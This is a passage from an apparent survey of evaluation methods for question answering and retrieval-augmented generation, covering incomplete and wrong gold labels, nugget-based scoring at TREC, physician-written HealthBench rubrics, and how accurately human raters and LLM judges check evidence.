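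Lin's third suggestion was to let assessors search interactively. They read some documents, pick up new words from them and search again, until they find few new ones or run out of time. This can reveal unexpected wordings, though assessors still can't be sure they have found everything. Chen and colleagues combined similar ideas to find the evidence for BrowseComp-Plus.

In *KILT*, Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) tried to fill the gaps in Natural Questions' labels with a small pool of passages, one from each of four search systems per question. They kept only passages that shared some words with the gold answer and asked three crowd workers whether each contained enough evidence. A passage became a new label if at least two workers thought it did. The average number of supporting Wikipedia pages rose from 1 to 1.57 per question. They acknowledge that there may be more supporting pages,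 because Wikipedia often repeats the same information.

The new labels also depend on doubtful judgements, since agreement between the workers was low, with a kappa of only 0.3. And because the passages had to share words with a known answer, the workers were unlikely to find different answers.

KILT gives credit for an answer only if the system also ranks a gold page first. This lowered one system's score on Natural Questions from 44.4% to 32.7%. Some of the answers that lost credit surely had poor evidence, but others may have had good evidence that wasn't labeled gold. Someone would have to read the pages to tell which, because the labels alone don't show it.

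### Labels that are wrong or out of date

A wrong label is worse than a missing one, because it can give credit to a wrong answer as well as deny it to a right one. The danger is greatest for difficult tests, because choosing questions that models fail also favors questions with wrong labels. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected very hard questions from experts and kept only those that leading models failed. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong labels, and the models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, but it keeps all 50 faulty ones because no model gives the "expected" answer. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

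Careful review could remove these questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. The exam's makers then ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%.

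In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts checked each one, several models tried it eight times, and the researchers made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the questions they didn't approve unchanged had faults only in the explanation, which doesn't affect scoring, and others were hard to verify, so the share of wrong answers is lower than the nearly three quarters that were corrected or left as uncertain.

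Some of the corrections are debatable too. One question is about a technique for speeding up language models, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question is what fraction of the draft's words the target accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the result. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer might defend the original.

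With the corrected labels, models scored about 7 to 10 points higher on average. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% and Gemini 3 Pro from 40.4% to 48.2%. Part of the gain may come from the method, since the models' own attempts helped show which labels to correct. The seven models in the published table stayed in the same order, except that the new scores broke a tie. The faulty labels affected some models more than others, with old scores ranging from 68% to 84% of the new ones, and the order held only because most of the gaps between models were large. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

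Audits of other tests have found similar problems. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) examined four datasets with labels for whether a text is consistent with its source. Several language models relabelled a sample, and two of the researchers reviewed every original label the models disagreed with. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset. The true rates may be higher, because nobody reviewed the labels the models agreed with. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes another audit, in which corrections to a test of writing database queries changed the ranking of the methods.

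Makers of new tests can catch some of these errors before release. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) required contributors to write out a full solution to each question, which revealed mistakes in several answers. All the contributors could then see each other's questions, and a language model looked for inconsistencies. Finally, contributors rechecked their own questions that no model had solved. This step targets the faulty questions that a difficulty filter lets through, and it takes little work because it covers only part of the test.

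Wang and colleagues removed questions whose answers change over time, to avoid outdated labels, along with some questions that had badly flawed labels. In total, they removed 590 of 3,610 items (16%) from Natural Questions but only 3% of those from TriviaQA. They kept other labels that they knew contained factual errors and judged the systems' answers against them, so their human scores reflect some of the labels' mistakes.

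### Turning past ratings into labels

Every human evaluation produces verdicts that later evaluations could reuse. Kamalloo and colleagues did this on a small scale when they added the accepted answers to the gold set. Bohnet and colleagues propose reusing a much larger set of ratings, which covers 16 systems with 1,000 questions each. This could give 16,000 distinct rated pairs, or fewer if systems returned the same ones.

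Such a store is a pool that grows with every evaluation, but it has the same weakness as TREC's pool. It covers the systems that contributed to it, but a new system that finds different evidence is in the same position as the top 2003 run after Lin removed its documents.

Evaluators can avoid this if they keep the rejected pairs as well as the accepted ones and don't treat a new pair as wrong. Suppose a new system answers 1,000 questions, and 560 of its outputs match an accepted pair, 140 match a rejected pair, and 300 are new. Counting every new pair as wrong would give a score of 56%, but the true score could be as high as 86%. If raters judge the 300 new pairs and accept 240, the score is 80%. The evaluation needs 300 new judgements instead of 1,000, and the next system may need even fewer if it returns many of the same pairs.

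Reusing stored judgments saves more work when systems often return the same answers. Short factual answers with an obvious supporting Wikipedia paragraph will recur often, and an LLM judge can match different wordings of the same answer. Two long explanations will rarely match, and a system that searches a different collection will return almost nothing that is in the store. If raters wrongly accept an answer-passage pair, every later system that returns it will also get undeserved credit.

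A judgment that a passage supports an answer stays valid longer than a judgment that the answer is true. If a stored paragraph from 2019 says that Clemson last won the championship in 2018, it will still support the answer "2018" after the team wins again, even though that answer will no longer be true. Evaluators can therefore keep their ratings of support as long as the passages stay the same, but they have to recheck the truth of answers that may have changed.

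## Scoring long answers against lists of required facts

To score long answers with gold labels, an evaluator can list the facts that a good answer should contain, which researchers call nuggets, and check each answer for those facts, however it words them. The evaluator then doesn't have to write down every acceptable answer in advance, which would be impossible for a question about the Boston Tea Party, for example, because two good explanations may not share a single sentence.

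### Facts in place of answers

In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees (2003) tried scoring answers against lists of facts at NIST, using 25 questions such as "What is mold?" and "Who is Colin Powell?" For each question, an assessor read all the systems' responses and a definition by the question's writer, then listed facts, called nuggets. The assessor had to be able to decide, yes or no, whether a response contained each nugget. The assessor then marked as vital the nuggets that a good definition had to include.

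For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six nuggets. Three were vital: that Reeve was an actor, that he had an accident, and his treatment. One system's response covered only the first two of these, so its recall was 2/3.

Recall can't be the whole score, because a system that returned every document in the collection would get full marks. Recall is usually balanced with precision, which here is the share of a response's facts that are on the list. But assessors found it unworkable to count all the facts in a response. For example, it is hard to say how many facts are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", which was part of the Reeve response.

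Voorhees therefore used length as a rough substitute. A response could use 100 characters for each nugget it contained, vital or not, and lost precision only if it went over its total allowance. The Reeve response contained three nuggets in about 170 characters, well under its allowance of 300, so its precision was 1. The final score combines recall *R* and precision *P* but treats recall as five times as important:

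*F* = 26*RP* / (25*P* + *R*).

This gives 0.68 for the Reeve response. Two assessors worked independently on each question, and their scores ranked the eight systems in the same order, except for two systems with nearly equal scores.

TREC's main question-answering task included definition questions later that year, alongside questions about single facts and lists, according to NIST's *Proceedings*. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a 2006 proposal to grade a nugget's importance by how many assessors consider it vital. Other researchers write each nugget as a question with one or more answers. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) favours this form because a question can have several valid answers, even in different languages, while a statement allows only one.

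According to Dietz (2026) in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, few researchers used the method for a long time because assessors had to compare every nugget with every response by hand. Language models can now do the comparison.

### From documents to a score

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the method for TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. Their program, AutoNuggetizer, used GPT-4o and worked in four steps:

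1. Assessors or a model grade the documents that the systems retrieved, and the program keeps those that are at least related to the question.
2. The model reads these documents and builds a list of up to 30 facts, each no longer than 12 words.
3. The model labels each fact "vital" or "okay" (useful but not essential), and the program keeps the 20 most important.
4. For each system's answer, the model decides whether the answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

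The main measure is strict vital recall,

*V* = (Σ *pᵢ*) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of vital nuggets and *pᵢ* is 1 if the answer fully contains vital nugget *i*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the question is why colonists threw tea into Boston harbour, and a system answers: "Colonists resented paying a tax on tea to a Parliament in which they had no seats. The Tea Act had also favoured the East India Company. In December 1773, protesters threw 342 chests of tea into the harbour."

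| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament taxed tea although colonists had no seats in it | Vital | Fully |
| The Tea Act let the East India Company ship tea directly to the colonies | Vital | Partly |
| Colonial merchants feared losing business | Vital | No |
| The governor wouldn't let the tea ships leave until someone paid the duty | Vital | No |
| Protesters destroyed 342 chests of tea | Okay | Fully |
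| Some protesters dressed as Mohawks | Okay | No |

The answer fully contains one of the four vital nuggets, so its strict vital recall is 0.25. It gets nothing for the number of chests, which isn't vital, or for its vague remark about the Tea Act. If partial matches earned half credit, the Tea Act remark would raise the score to 0.375.

In 2024, assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write nuggets from scratch, and about an hour to edit the model's draft list. Pradeep and colleagues compared the fully automatic ranking of 45 systems with rankings in which assessors did the matching. Kendall's tau was 0.89 when the assessors had edited the model's nuggets and 0.73 when they had written their own. Part of this difference comes from the number of questions, because 36 had edited lists and only 20 had lists written from scratch. With 20 of the edited lists, tau was 0.83. Pradeep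 and colleagues suggest that the drafts may also have influenced the assessors who edited them.

Agreement was much lower within single questions. For the edited lists, tau averaged 0.49 when the whole process was automatic and 0.66 when a model did only the matching.

### The TREC 2025 track

The 2025 track used 105 longer questions. In one, a person wants to know how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of different sports. Systems had to answer in at most 400 words and cite their evidence. Models split each question into simpler parts, nine for the one about sport, and people checked the result. Assessors then graded documents from 0 to 4 according to how many of these parts each one covered.

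NIST's assessors had time for only 22 of the 105 questions. They chose the 22 they preferred, so these may not be typical of the full set.

Upadhyay and colleagues scored the answers in four ways. The table's last column gives Kendall's tau with the fully manual ranking, calculated from the published strict vital recall of the 20 systems that have a fully manual score.

| Setting | Relevance of documents | Nuggets | Matching | Tau |
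|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | Assessors | Models draft, assessors edit | Assessors | – |
| Automatic matching | Assessors | Models draft, assessors edit | Model | 0.84 |
| Automatic nuggets and matching | Assessors | Models | Model | 0.78 |
| Fully automatic | Models | Models | Model | 0.82 |

Even the "fully manual" setting starts from model-drafted nuggets, so the automatic settings may agree with it better than they would with lists that people wrote from scratch, as in 2024.

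Upadhyay and colleagues found that agreement on strict vital recall was strongest when a model did only the matching, and weakest when models also judged which documents were relevant. Automating the relevance judgements therefore seems to reduce agreement the most, which makes sense because mistakes at that stage affect the later steps. If a model discards the only document that mentions the governor's refusal, the refusal won't become a nugget and no answer can get credit for it. But agreement falls mainly on scores for individual questions. For whole systems, the three values of tau are too close together to show which step matters most.

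With the same edited nuggets, all 20 systems scored higher when GPT-4.1 did the matching than when assessors did, by about 9 percentage points on average. One system rose from 30% to 46% and another only from 27% to 31%, so a 3-point gap became a 15-point one. In 2024, GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a model's leniency by subtracting a fixed amount, and shouldn't compare automatic scores with manual ones.

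The track also evaluated search on its own. The published scores for the top 30 results ranked by each of 46 systems give a tau of about 0.92 between automatic and manual relevance judgements. But when teams submitted automatic labels for individual documents, the best submissions gave the same grade as the assessors only 30% to 34% of the time. These percentages overstate how well some submissions did, since one that matched 32% of the grades had a kappa of 0.01, which is about chance level. The highest kappa was 0.21.

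Such poor labels can still rank search systems well, because errors on individual documents can cancel out in the averages or affect all the systems about equally. The labels are therefore much more useful for ranking systems than for choosing which documents models should extract nuggets from. Researchers still dispute whether they can replace human judgements.

### False claims and unexpected points

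If the answer about the Tea Party also claimed that George Washington led the protest, its strict vital recall would still be 0.25, because the measure counts only the vital facts that are present. The 400-word limit discourages padding, as Voorhees's length allowance did, but one false sentence takes up little space.

Pradeep and colleagues state that their measure covers only recall. TREC's separate support scores from 2025 show how much recall and support results can differ. That support score is the share of citations that assessors judged to support the sentence they were attached to, with half credit for partial support.

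| System | Strict vital recall | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 39% | 36% |
| uema2lab_base | 27% | 7% |
| no-llm-refined | 6% | 84% |

The system with the best support score had the lowest nugget score of the 20. By contrast, uema2lab_base came ninth on nuggets even though hardly any of its citations supported what it wrote. Its statements may still have been true, but a reader who saw only the nugget scores wouldn't know that the citations rarely supported them.

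An answer also gets no credit for a correct point that isn't on the list. For example, the Tea Act threatened smugglers' profits by making legal tea cheaper. A historian might consider this more important than the merchants' fears, but an answer that explained it would get no credit under the six nuggets above. In the 2003 test, mentioning the remake of *Rear Window* earned no credit because it wasn't among Reeve's nuggets.

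Nuggets solve part of the coverage problem, because an answer can express the facts in any words and any order. But the list still has to include the right facts. When assessors or models take the facts from documents that the participating systems retrieved, the list, like other pooled labels, can miss facts that appear only in documents none of those systems retrieved.

### Writing the list before seeing the answers

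Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026, *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*) avoided this dependence in DRAGUN, another TREC 2025 track. Systems in this track help readers decide how far to trust a news article. Three assessors researched each of 30 articles on the open web before seeing any system's output. They wrote questions that a reader should ask, each with one or more short answers and a source. One assessor then combined their work into one list of at most ten questions, each worth four, two or one points depending on its importance.

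One of the articles, from the technology site *The Verge*, reports that Epic Games is suing Apple. A four-point question asks what *The Verge* is. The question has three answers, which cover the site's owner and location, its political leaning and reputation for accuracy, and its record with fact-checkers. A report that fully gives one answer and partly gives another earns 4 × (1 + 0.5) / 3 = 2 points. The final score is the report's total divided by the points available.

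DRAGUN had two tasks. In one, systems proposed ten questions that a reader should investigate, and assessors judged how many questions on their own list these covered. In the main task, systems wrote a 250-word report, and assessors checked it for the listed answers. Zhang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, repeat the assessors' work after seeing some examples of their verdicts. Kendall's tau between the model's ranking and the assessors' was 0.678 for the 33 submissions of questions and 0.872 for the 26 submissions of reports.

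The lower figure may be partly due to how the assessors worked. For each question on their list, they looked at only the one or two proposed questions that search models had picked as most similar, and all other pairs counted as no match. The model judged every pair, so it could have credited a good match that no assessor saw.

Single verdicts were again less reliable than rankings. The model and the assessors agreed on 86.7% of verdicts about answers in reports, but about 86% of the human verdicts were "none", meaning the report had nothing to do with the listed answer. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50.

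Assessors could also mark a report as contradicting a listed answer, and Zhang and colleagues report these contradictions as a separate score. Assessors found contradictions in only 0.8% of 15,428 checks. The checks covered only the listed answers, so this low rate doesn't mean the reports were nearly free of errors. If a report falsely stated that the journalist used to work for Apple, assessors could mark a contradiction only if a listed answer concerned the journalist's career.

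Writing the list first also has a drawback, because some answers that assessors found on the open web may not be in the fixed collection the systems have to search. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they want to know which answers every system missed, and a list taken from the systems' own output can't show that.

### Keeping people in charge of the nuggets

Dietz objects to having people edit a model's list, as TREC's assessors do, because people tend to accept a suggestion they see before forming their own opinion. Dietz built an alternative tool in which the person always acts first. An expert reading about the avocado trade might highlight a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico and note that the fruit's popularity has led to more crime. A model then rewrites the note as a clear question, which the expert can edit. The model is not allowed to suggest nuggets of its own.

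The tool then shows which systems' answers would match the new nugget, with the relevant quotations. If the wording is too narrow, no answer will match, and if it is too broad, nearly all of them will. The expert can fix this before using the nugget for scoring. Experts can also mark a nugget as "avoid", so that an answer containing it loses points. They can penalise the claim about Washington this way, but only if someone has listed it.

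This design makes it clear who chose each criterion, but Dietz describes a prototype and doesn't test whether it leads to better scores. The experts get their ideas from the systems' answers, which the tool shows them in random order and without names, so they may overlook facts that no system mentioned. DRAGUN's assessors, by contrast, did their own research. At the end, experts check whether the ranking fits their impression of the systems and can change the weights if it doesn't. This check can reveal a bad nugget, but it could also lead experts to adjust the weights until their favourite system wins.

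### Physicians' rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies the same idea to medical advice. It has 5,000 realistic conversations about health, each with its own rubric written by physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) gives two of the criteria. One adds 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and the other subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

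Suppose a rubric gives 7 points for the statement about antibiotics and 5 for asking how long the patient has been ill, and subtracts 8 for advising the patient to take leftover antibiotics. A reply that makes the correct statement but gives the bad advice scores (7 − 8) / 12, or about −0.08. Strict vital recall does not count the bad advice, so the same reply would score 0.5 if both positive criteria were vital.

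Agnoli and colleagues used these rubrics to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the Overviews made it. A list of only required facts would have missed all of these errors, but the rubrics miss any error the physicians didn't foresee.

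HealthBench's criteria include judgements about what a good reply should do, as well as facts, and physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had checked a reply against the same criterion, and found disagreement in 22.5% of them. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51.

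In practice, a model usually does the grading. Agnoli and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on a sample of 3,000 gradings, averaging the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The model scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against each other. Supporters of automatic judges propose agreement between human graders as the standard, but that standard is low here.

*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench's rubrics because the physicians who wrote them didn't have to link each criterion to published evidence or explain why one was worth more than another. GAPS generates its rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. This makes it easier to trace a criterion to its source, but it may not help when no guideline covers a patient's situation.

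Better rubrics may not remove much of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion physicians were applying explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out something they needed to know, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the information was complete but the medical evidence was uncertain. Evaluators could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by writing more complete questions, as SimpleQA's trainers did for short answers. The reduction would probably be small, because these differences between conversations explained only about 3% of the variation.

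## How accurately people find and read evidence

Evaluators use human ratings to check both gold labels and automatic judges, which makes sense only if the ratings are mostly right. Researchers can test this more directly by giving raters claims already known to be true or false and counting the correct verdicts. Agreement between raters can't establish accuracy, because several people can overlook the same mistake. In such tests so far, accuracy has depended heavily on whether raters had to find the evidence or only read it.

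### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task in *DeepFact*. They recruited PhD students who had published peer-reviewed work in their fields, which included public health, education and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions, which AI systems answered with long reports. Each student then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking and judged about 40 sentences from each against the published literature. A sentence could fail even if it matched the paper it cited, since that paper might be outdated or one-sided. If any part of a sentence was wrong or unproven, the whole sentence counted as unsupported.

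Almost a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, while reporting high confidence.

Huang and colleagues made the false claims by inserting errors into real sentences from the reports, using the kinds of errors that AI systems had made in a pilot study. In a sentence about antibiotic resistance that credited two papers with different findings, they swapped the papers. In another, they changed the number of resistance genes in farm soil from about one per 1,000 bacteria to one per 300. A report on language learning listed persistence as one of several factors in good listening scores, and they changed it to the main factor. For the true claims, they chose sentences that made a narrow statement and cited a source for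 it. A language model and then a person checked that the source supported the statement.

Of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, 120 were false, probably because false claims are much easier to produce. Someone who changes 1,000 to 300 in a sentence about soil bacteria knows that it now contains an error, even if they know nothing about the subject, but they would have to check the whole sentence to certify it as true.

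This imbalance makes the 60.8% hard to interpret. A specialist who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%, but the specialists didn't know that most of the hidden claims were false. They judged 87 of the 143 correctly. If those 87 include all 23 true claims, the specialists caught 64 of the 120 errors. If those 87 include none, the specialists caught 87 errors. They therefore missed between 28% and 47% of the errors.

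The specialists' overall accuracy was probably higher on ordinary sentences, most of which are true. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the sentences in the test set were unsupported. If the specialists accept 87% of true sentences and catch 56% of false ones, which would fit their results on the hidden claims, they would judge about 79% of ordinary sentences correctly. They would still miss 44% of the errors, even though the purpose of the exercise is to find them.

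The known answers seem sound. About a month later, Huang and colleagues showed the specialists how they had made the hidden claims, and the specialists then agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts. However, the results seem to come from only five people, since each specialist checked three of the 15 reports in the test set.

### Better judgement or better evidence

The specialists then revised their verdicts with the help of AI verifiers, in a procedure called audit-then-score. A verifier searches the literature and gives a verdict on each claim, with reasons. If its verdict differs from the current one, the specialist compares the evidence on both sides and decides which verdict to keep. The researchers then score the verifier against the revised verdicts.

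Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 86.0% and 90.9% over three audits with increasingly strong verifiers. Huang and colleagues count four rounds because they include the unaided one. The table breaks down the first audit, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Specialist, unaided | AI verifier | Claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
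| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | | 143 | 115 |

After the audit, the specialists were right about 28 more claims than they had been alone, and about 11 more than the verifier, so both sides contributed. The specialists settled 51 of the 63 disputes correctly, or 81%, compared with their unaided accuracy of 60.8%, so they seem to be better at weighing evidence than at finding it. The comparison isn't exact, because the disputed claims may have been easier than the rest.

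The later gains probably came more from the machine verifiers, which got stronger, than from the specialists, who were the same people throughout. A specialist normally re-examines a claim only when a verifier disputes it, so a mistake that both have made remains until a later verifier finds something new. Huang and colleagues also had AI agents audit each other, and a weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as the reverse. They conclude that the results were limited by the available evidence, not the auditor's skill.

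Repetition may have helped too, since the specialists saw some claims up to four times. They may also have become more suspicious, which would raise their score on a set of mostly false claims. We can't tell from the combined figure whether they began to reject more of the true claims as well. The 90.9% is therefore good evidence that specialists can judge such claims well when a strong verifier has done the searching, but weak evidence that they became better judges.

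Huang and colleagues used the same audits to label the ordinary claims, and they rank verifiers against those labels. Their own verifier scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1, and the best rival scored 69.1%. Versions of their verifier had supplied the evidence in two of the three audits, so some of its lead may come from its influence on the labels. But no rival beat it on the hidden claims either, whose answers the researchers had fixed beforehand.

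### Reading a passage that a system supplies

TREC's assessors had an easier task in 2024. They read one sentence from a system's answer and the first passage it cited, then judged whether the passage gave full, partial or no support. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared the assessors' judgments with GPT-4o's on 10,907 of these pairs from 45 systems in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*.

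On 22 topics, the assessors labelled from scratch and agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 pairs. Random labelling at the same rates would have produced about 34% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors.

On 14 other topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72%, and kappa to about 0.57. This may be anchoring, where an earlier suggestion influences a person's judgment, which Dietz's nugget tool is designed to avoid. If an answer blames a couple's break-up on their age gap, and the passage mentions both but doesn't connect them, one assessor might call this partial support and another no support. An assessor who has just seen "partial support" has little reason to overrule it. Thakur and colleagues observe that these assessors tended to accept the label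 unless it was an obvious mistake.

But seeing the label "full support" may also help an assessor go back and find a relevant line they had missed. The 14 topics may have been easier, too. To separate these explanations, assessors would have to judge the same pairs with and without labels, including some deliberately wrong labels, and their judgments would have to be compared with known correct answers.

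*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares several ways of helping people check facts, using examples on which the AI assistant was unsure. Showing raters only the evidence that the assistant had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's own verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no harm. Raters relied too much on some of the other forms of help, which included the assistant's verdict. These raised accuracy most when the assistant was right but lowered it most when the assistant was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. Based on these results, TREC would do better to show its assessors the relevant lines of a passage than a label.

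Anchoring isn't inevitable, though. In the first DeepFact audit, the specialists saw both verdicts and reasons, yet they gave up a correct verdict for the verifier's wrong one in only 4 of 23 cases. They knew their subject, and the researchers had warned them that the verifier made mistakes.

### Judging the disagreements again

To find out who was more often right, Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed, and had another person judge them from scratch. Where the assessor had not seen GPT-4o's label, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. Where the assessor had seen it, the figures were 52% and 37%. In the remaining cases, the new judge chose the label that neither had chosen.

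These percentages don't measure how often the new judge would agree with either side overall. Suppose GPT-4o and an assessor judge 1,000 pairs from scratch and disagree on 440, as the 56% agreement implies. At the measured rates, the new judge would side with GPT-4o on about 224 of the 440 and with the assessor on about 136. Overall agreement also depends on the other 560 pairs, which nobody judged again. If the new judge accepted 95% of the verdicts GPT-4o and the assessor shared on those pairs, overall agreement would be 76% with GPT-4o and 67% with the assessor. If the new judge accepted only 60%, it would be 56% and 47%.

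The same selection explains why kappa between the new judge and the assessors was as low as −0.03. The sample left out every pair the assessors were most likely to have got right, so the low kappa doesn't mean that they chose labels at random.

GPT-4o leads by about nine points in both scenarios, so the sample does favour it. But the result depends on one new judge, who found full support in half of the disputed pairs, whereas the assessors had found no support in 47% of them. The new judge may have sided with GPT-4o mainly because both were more lenient than the assessors. A second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more often, but this adds little evidence because language models may well share the same weaknesses.

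Like Nahum and colleagues, Huang and colleagues rechecked only the items in older datasets where a model disagreed with the published label, so the check could only raise their verifier's score. The verifier's estimated accuracy on one dataset rose from 84.6% to 94.7%.

Trained assessors misread a fair number of short passages, even with the evidence in front of them. When Thakur and colleagues examined individual mistakes, they found that assessors sometimes missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage. One assessor found no support for the statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, although the passage gave their ages as 19 and 19. Assessors also accepted some sentences that had no support in the passage, perhaps because they already believed them. GPT-4o tended to miss the end of a sentence, or to label a passage as partial support when it was only on the same theme.

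### Long answers and confident wording

The passages at TREC were usually 500 to 1,000 characters long. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) found, using questions from ELI5, that raters have a harder time with long answers on unfamiliar subjects. The raters were volunteers, mostly computer science students, who spent about two minutes on each pair of answers. They could use Wikipedia, but said they often didn't know the subject and found partly correct answers especially difficult. One such answer from the system sensibly explains that white paint on boats is cheap and easy to clean, but adds that many boats have "an airbreathing function".

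The volunteers could still see large differences, and preferred answers written by people to the system's by 68% to 14%. In another comparison, they judged two answers from the system, one written after it read relevant documents and the other after it read random ones. They preferred the first by only 40% to 33%, and called the rest ties. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the system was ignoring its documents, and their other measurements support this. On its own, though, a near tie could also mean that the volunteers couldn't judge the facts.

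Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired people with degrees in the relevant subjects to judge answers, which took them 15 to 30 minutes per question. One expert noticed that an answer wrongly credited blood thinners with breaking down clots. The researchers compared 50 of the experts' written explanations with 50 from crowdworkers in an earlier study. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times, though the two groups had judged different questions. In fields with several experts, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. The experts disagreed because they gave different weight to qualities such as completeness.

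Raters are also less likely to notice errors in confident prose. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer in different tones and had crowdworkers check the answers for errors using Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error.

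| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None specified | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the answers where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked a small sample and knew the purpose of the experiment, but those limitations don't easily explain such a wide gap.

Time pressure is a more likely cause. The crowdworkers were paid £0.60 per pair of answers and typically earned more than £13 an hour. They must usually have spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error, which is too little time for most people to look up many facts.

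Inattention doesn't seem to have been the problem. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question, and raters gave them the lower score more than 97% of the time. But the raters also marked these answers as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have formed an overall impression and let it affect their other judgments.

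In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers gave short answers with several major factual errors almost the same ratings as correct ones. Experts noticed more of the errors, but not all of them.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, have a more reliable standard because they took pairs of long factual answers and inserted errors into one answer of each pair. Three non-experts called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the right answer in 77% of the others, where guessing would have given 50%. GPT-4o judges that could search the web got about 80% right. Without search, their accuracy ranged from 63% to 78%, depending on the prompt.

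### Whole answers or single sentences

Splitting a long answer into sentences may make it easier to rate. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CQA-EVAL* with six physicians as raters and 100 questions from patients. Each question had three answers, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three raters judged each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it explained the risks, once as a whole and once sentence by sentence, for up to six sentences.

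Bologna and colleagues use Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible labels. The ranges in the table come from two ways of counting the sentence ratings.

| Quality | Whole answer: κ | Single sentences: κ |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Explains the risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

Raters can often decide whether a single sentence is medically correct without reading the rest of the answer. Relevance depends more on context, because a sentence that gives background may look irrelevant until the next one applies it to the patient. To decide whether an answer explains the risks, raters have to consider what it should have mentioned, and they disagreed about this under both methods.

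The improvement in agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks. Under the sentence method, the three sources had average correctness scores of 0.93 to 0.99. If raters marked 97% of answers correct at random, any two would agree about 94% of the time, which gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.88 on a yes-or-no scale. The high agreement may therefore mainly reflect how few errors the raters found. Bologna and colleagues did not plant errors in the answers, so they couldn't tell whether the raters had missed any.

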